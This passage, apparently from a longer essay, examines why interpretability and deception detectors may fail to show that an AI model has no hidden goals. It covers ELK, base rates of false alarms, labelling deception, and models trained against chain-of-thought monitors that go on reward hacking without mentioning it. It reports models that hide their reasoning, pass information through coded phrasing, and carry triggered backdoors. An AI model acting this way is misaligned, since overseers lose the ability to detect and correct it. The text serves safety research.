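This answers Quine's problem well when two accounts of a model's aims agree about what it would do in every possible situation. No answer is hidden just because facts about the model don't settle which account is right, and a developer can safely use either. The answer is weaker when the accounts agree only in the situations that anyone has checked. For example, an assistant that recommends one cloud company may be honest or biased, and an inspector who has considered only the honest explanation has no particular reason to test the assistant with a customer whom the company would suit badly.

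## Whether anyone could show that nothing remains hidden

An inspector who finds a hidden goal in a neural network can show other people the evidence, and they can repeat the test. It is harder to show that there are no hidden goals, because that requires searching the whole network with a tool known to rarely miss them. A complete search is possible in principle, since every weight is in a file of known size. But nobody knows how often the available tools miss a hidden goal, so even a search of the whole file could prove little.

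### The last hundredth of a per cent

Suppose researchers understood 99.99% of a model with a trillion parameters, or weights. The number they didn't understand would be

$$10^{12} \times (1 - 0.9999) = 10^8,$$

or 100 million. GPT-1, the 2018 language model that Gao hopes to make interpretable, had about 117 million parameters, so the remainder would be nearly as big as an entire early language model.

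The comparison exaggerates the danger in one way, because GPT-1's weights worked together, while the leftover weights might be scattered through the network and do nothing by themselves. But a hidden behaviour doesn't need its own language model. It can use the parts that researchers understand, such as those that read text and write code, and add only a small mechanism that redirects them. If the residual stream holds 10,000 numbers per token, a neuron of the kind Cammarata audited has about 30,000 weights, so 100 million weights are enough for more than 3,000 such neurons. A trigger like the one for the year 2024 might need far fewer. The leftover weights would also probably belong mostly to rarely used mechanisms, since researchers tend to understand the most used ones first.

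### When almost every alarm is false

Inspectors could instead stop trying to explain everything and watch for deception directly. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive acts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and suppose one act in 10,000 is deceptive. A million acts would include 100 deceptive ones, and the detector would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest acts. The share of flags that are real would be

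$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%,$$

or fewer than one in 100. For half the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest act in 10,500. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their probes to a false-alarm rate of 1% when they tested them on agents, which is about a hundred times too high for this purpose.

The detector is more useful for the acts it clears. Only five of the 989,906 cleared acts would be deceptive, or about one in 200,000, a twentieth of the rate before screening. A company that can tolerate an occasional failure might accept that. But anyone who concluded from the screening that every cleared act was honest would be wrong, and would have no way of knowing which five to recheck.

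### Deception that nobody can label

To test whether a detector catches 95% of deceptive acts, researchers need some acts they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks these examples. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. To label an act as strategic deception, a researcher must know what the model believed and wanted, which is much of what the detector is supposed to reveal.

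A poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent will believe, but a lot of deceptive behaviour has a simpler cause. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs off to play, may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. One way to tell whether the dog is bluffing is to see what it does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting out of habit.

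Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they don't think anyone can tell without further experiments. Until those are done, nobody can say whether a deception detector should flag the summaries.

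They raise the same doubt about the models that misbehave when triggered. Probes predicted the code-writing models' bad behaviour almost perfectly, but if those models were acting on reflex, the result may not carry over to a model that deceives people for a reason.

Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being dishonest. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, which MASK counts as dishonest. But it also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write prompts like these, AI safety researcher was one of its most common answers. The model may have been acting, and an actor who says something false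 on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience. The insider-trading scenario in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes has the same weakness, because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. The effect was much weaker when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. They think the plain statement changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, the model was mistaken rather than lying when it called itself Qwen.

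Researchers can partly work around these problems. They can label an act as deceptive when the model admits it in its chain of thought, but a detector that passes this test may recognise only deception that a model writes down. They can look more broadly for any statement the model knows to be false, but they still have to establish what it knows. They can train a false belief into a model, but they then have to check that the model acquired it, which is especially difficult if they have also trained the model to hide it.

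Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents as they carry out tasks, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. But behaviour in realistic settings usually has many possible explanations, and current models might not deceive strategically there at all.

Detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they point out that nobody could currently demonstrate it. This matters because a company is unlikely to pause a product because of a result from a detector whose accuracy is unknown.

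Even with perfect labels, a detector needs something consistent to detect. If a model were just an enormous table of stored replies, nothing inside the table would distinguish the lies from the rest. Less extremely, a model could tend to deceive in the way that Dennett's chess program tended to move its queen early, without that tendency being written anywhere in its code. Smith and colleagues don't expect language models to work in exactly this way. They think strategic deception is identifiable in principle, as it is in intelligent animals, but that researchers lack good examples of it.

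### A reader that learns what people believe

Researchers could avoid labeling deception by training a second system to report what the first one knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the main difficulty with this approach in December 2021 and called it Eliciting Latent Knowledge, or ELK. According to *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, the core of the problem is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

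Their standard example is an AI that guards a diamond. One network, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a screen playing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, the camera will show a diamond. The predictor may still represent the theft, because it has to work out where the picture comes from. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

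Two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" answers according to what the predictor represents. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers accordingly.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it behind a screen | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

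If $z$ stands for the predictor's activations, $q$ for a question and $D$ for the set of training cases, then

$$R_{\text{direct}}(z, q) = R_{\text{human}}(z, q) \quad \text{for every } (z, q) \in D,$$

because people believe the right answer in every case where they can supply it. The two reporters therefore get the same training score. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the stated worry is that a search for any mapping that fits will find the human simulator. Imitating people may simply be easier than translating an unfamiliar way of representing the world.

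Staging some thefts with a second, hidden camera would help, but the reporter could still learn to predict what someone watching both cameras would believe. It would then give the wrong answer about a theft that neither camera revealed. Activation verbalisers could fail in the same way if their training rewards answers that people judge to be right. Such a verbaliser could be accurate on everything its trainers could check while giving answers that are only plausible on the rest.

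### The proposed answers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for solutions in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, according to its *ELK prize results*. ARC tests a proposal by trying to describe a situation in which training would still produce a bad reporter. A proposal could win by handling the situations ARC had already listed, even if ARC then found a new one in which it failed.

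Some entrants noticed that the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, and suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's activations. But a reporter could use those activations as random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, so its answers would vary a lot without becoming more truthful.

A more promising idea was to reward a reporter when its answers help another AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's activations. ARC objected that a reporter could pass on information whether or not its answers were true. It could use small differences in phrasing as a code, or make up answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent would make this harder but might not prevent it. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders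 use a similar reward, so ARC's objection is another reason not to treat a good reconstruction as proof that a description is true.

Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters that change their answers abruptly. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the screen goes up faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The last two thefts are almost identical, so a direct translator should describe them in almost the same way. A human simulator would suddenly switch from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". The weakness is that the predictor's activations may not change smoothly with the world. If the predictor stores something like sentences, a small change such as inserting "not" can greatly change the meaning.

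Other proposals limited how many of the predictor's activations the reporter could use, or compressed the activations first. ARC replied that working out what a person will believe sometimes takes less information than working out what is true, so these limits could favour the wrong reporter.

All of these objections concern what training might produce in an unlucky case, and ARC acknowledges that some of them need more pessimistic assumptions than others. Experimental results have been more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced 12 datasets and models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still often recover the right answer from the models' activations, even on harder questions than those used to train the probes. However, the researchers knew the right answers, and there was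 an obvious reason for the models to keep representing them, since they still had to answer correctly when Bob wasn't mentioned.

Christiano suggested a way around the translation problem in November 2022. An inspector may only need to know that the camera is showing a diamond for a different reason than usual, without working out whether the predictor represents the diamond as still there. This requires an account of the usual reason that is good enough to distinguish a theft from a harmless change, such as new lighting.

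Theoretical results since then have been less encouraging. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) presents an impossibility result that applies even if the feedback during training is perfect. Perfect feedback can't distinguish the two reporters in the diamond example either, because both answer every training question correctly. As with other theorems about what cannot be checked, the result's relevance to real systems depends largely on whether they meet its assumptions. ELK has no accepted general solution.

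### When training spoils the reading

A monitor that works well can stop working if developers train against it. Suppose a model earns

$$\text{reward} = \text{task score} - \lambda \times \text{suspicion},$$

where the suspicion score comes from a monitor that reads the chain of thought. A model can raise its reward by giving up a shortcut that improves its task score, or by taking the shortcut and not mentioning it. The silent shortcut earns more, because the model keeps the higher task score and avoids the penalty.

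Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score by an unintended shortcut) affected the model's chain of thought. During training, language about shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

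If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end. Silent ones rose from 11 to 46, while the rest fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

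In 2025, OpenAI researchers showed that reading a model's chain of thought could catch cheating on coding tasks far more accurately than watching its actions alone, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. When they trained models against that monitor, the models learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Researchers have also shown that models can sometimes evade monitors that read their activations.

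Even if developers follow Amodei's advice and keep their monitors out of training, they can make the results unreliable by keeping only the models that pass. Suppose a training method always produces deceptive models, and a scan catches 95% of them. A company that kept retraining until a model passed would need 20 attempts on average, and the model it released would still be deceptive. The scan would have been useful if the company had changed its training method after the first alarm.

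Inspectors may also fail to notice that a model has become able to avoid them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. When the UK's AI Security Institute tests new models, it now tracks several properties that make agents easier to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

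### Who checks the explanations

If AI systems write most of the explanations of a large model, someone has to decide whether to believe them. People could check a random sample. Suppose an AI describes the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, and a person checks 1,000 of the descriptions and finds no mistakes. If a fraction $p$ of all the descriptions are wrong, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{1{,}000}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

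$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1{,}000} \approx 0.3\%.$$

The person could be fairly confident that no more than 0.3% of the descriptions were wrong, but that could still mean 90,000 wrong descriptions. Sampling is also unlikely to catch an AI that misleads people selectively. If it wrote 20 false descriptions, all about the features that mattered most, a random sample of 1,000 would have less than one chance in 1,000 of including any.

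Testing explanations in ways that don't depend on who wrote them is safer. Tigges and colleagues did this when they checked their agents' descriptions against what the neurons did. But such tests cover only the passages somebody chooses, and only one neuron at a time. To conclude that a model has no hidden goal, someone must judge how millions of parts work together, and no comparable test exists for that.

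A second AI could review the first one's work, but the two might well make the same mistakes if they came from the same company and learned from similar data. Any layered defence has this weakness. The ELK problem also applies, because an AI rewarded for convincing explanations may learn to be convincing rather than correct. Barez and colleagues list false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, and point to recent calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and could prove wrong.

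When a proof is too long to read, mathematicians can use a small program to check every step, so they don't need to trust whoever wrote it. An AI might be able to write such proofs about another AI's behaviour, but someone would still have to state precisely what the proof should establish, and nobody has a mathematical definition of having no hidden aims. A proof of a narrower property, such as never sending a certain command, would be useful but wouldn't rule out hidden aims.

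### Systems that nobody may inspect

Even a perfect method would work only on models whose internals inspectors could access. Probes, the Jacobian lens, activation verbalisers and retraining all need a model's weights or activations. Anyone can download the weights of open models such as Llama and Qwen. The companies behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini let people send prompts but keep the weights of their leading models private, partly because anyone who copied them would have the product. Outsiders therefore need the owner's permission to inspect the internals of those models.

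Governments could require access, but the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the main public bodies that test advanced models, is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute plans to work with companies to develop good practice, which might later inform formal standards. Companies can decline to take part in an arrangement like this.

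Access would be less risky for owners if an inspector worked on the company's own computers, or sent in tests and received only the results. The company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, so the inspector could later confirm that the file was the same. The fingerprint alone wouldn't show that the company's public service was running that file. The inspection would also apply only to that version, because further training can give a model a new hidden behaviour, as researchers do when they build a model organism.

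The claim that no AI could conceal anything also covers systems that inspectors don't know about. Someone can download an open model, retrain it at home and tell no one. A government or a criminal group can also keep a model secret. A law requiring inspection would reach only the owners whom the authorities could identify and compel, and those with something to hide would have the most reason to avoid it. Interpretability researchers might one day be able to show that no AI could hide anything from an inspector with full access to it, but they would also need to locate every AI before they could say that none was able to conceal anything.
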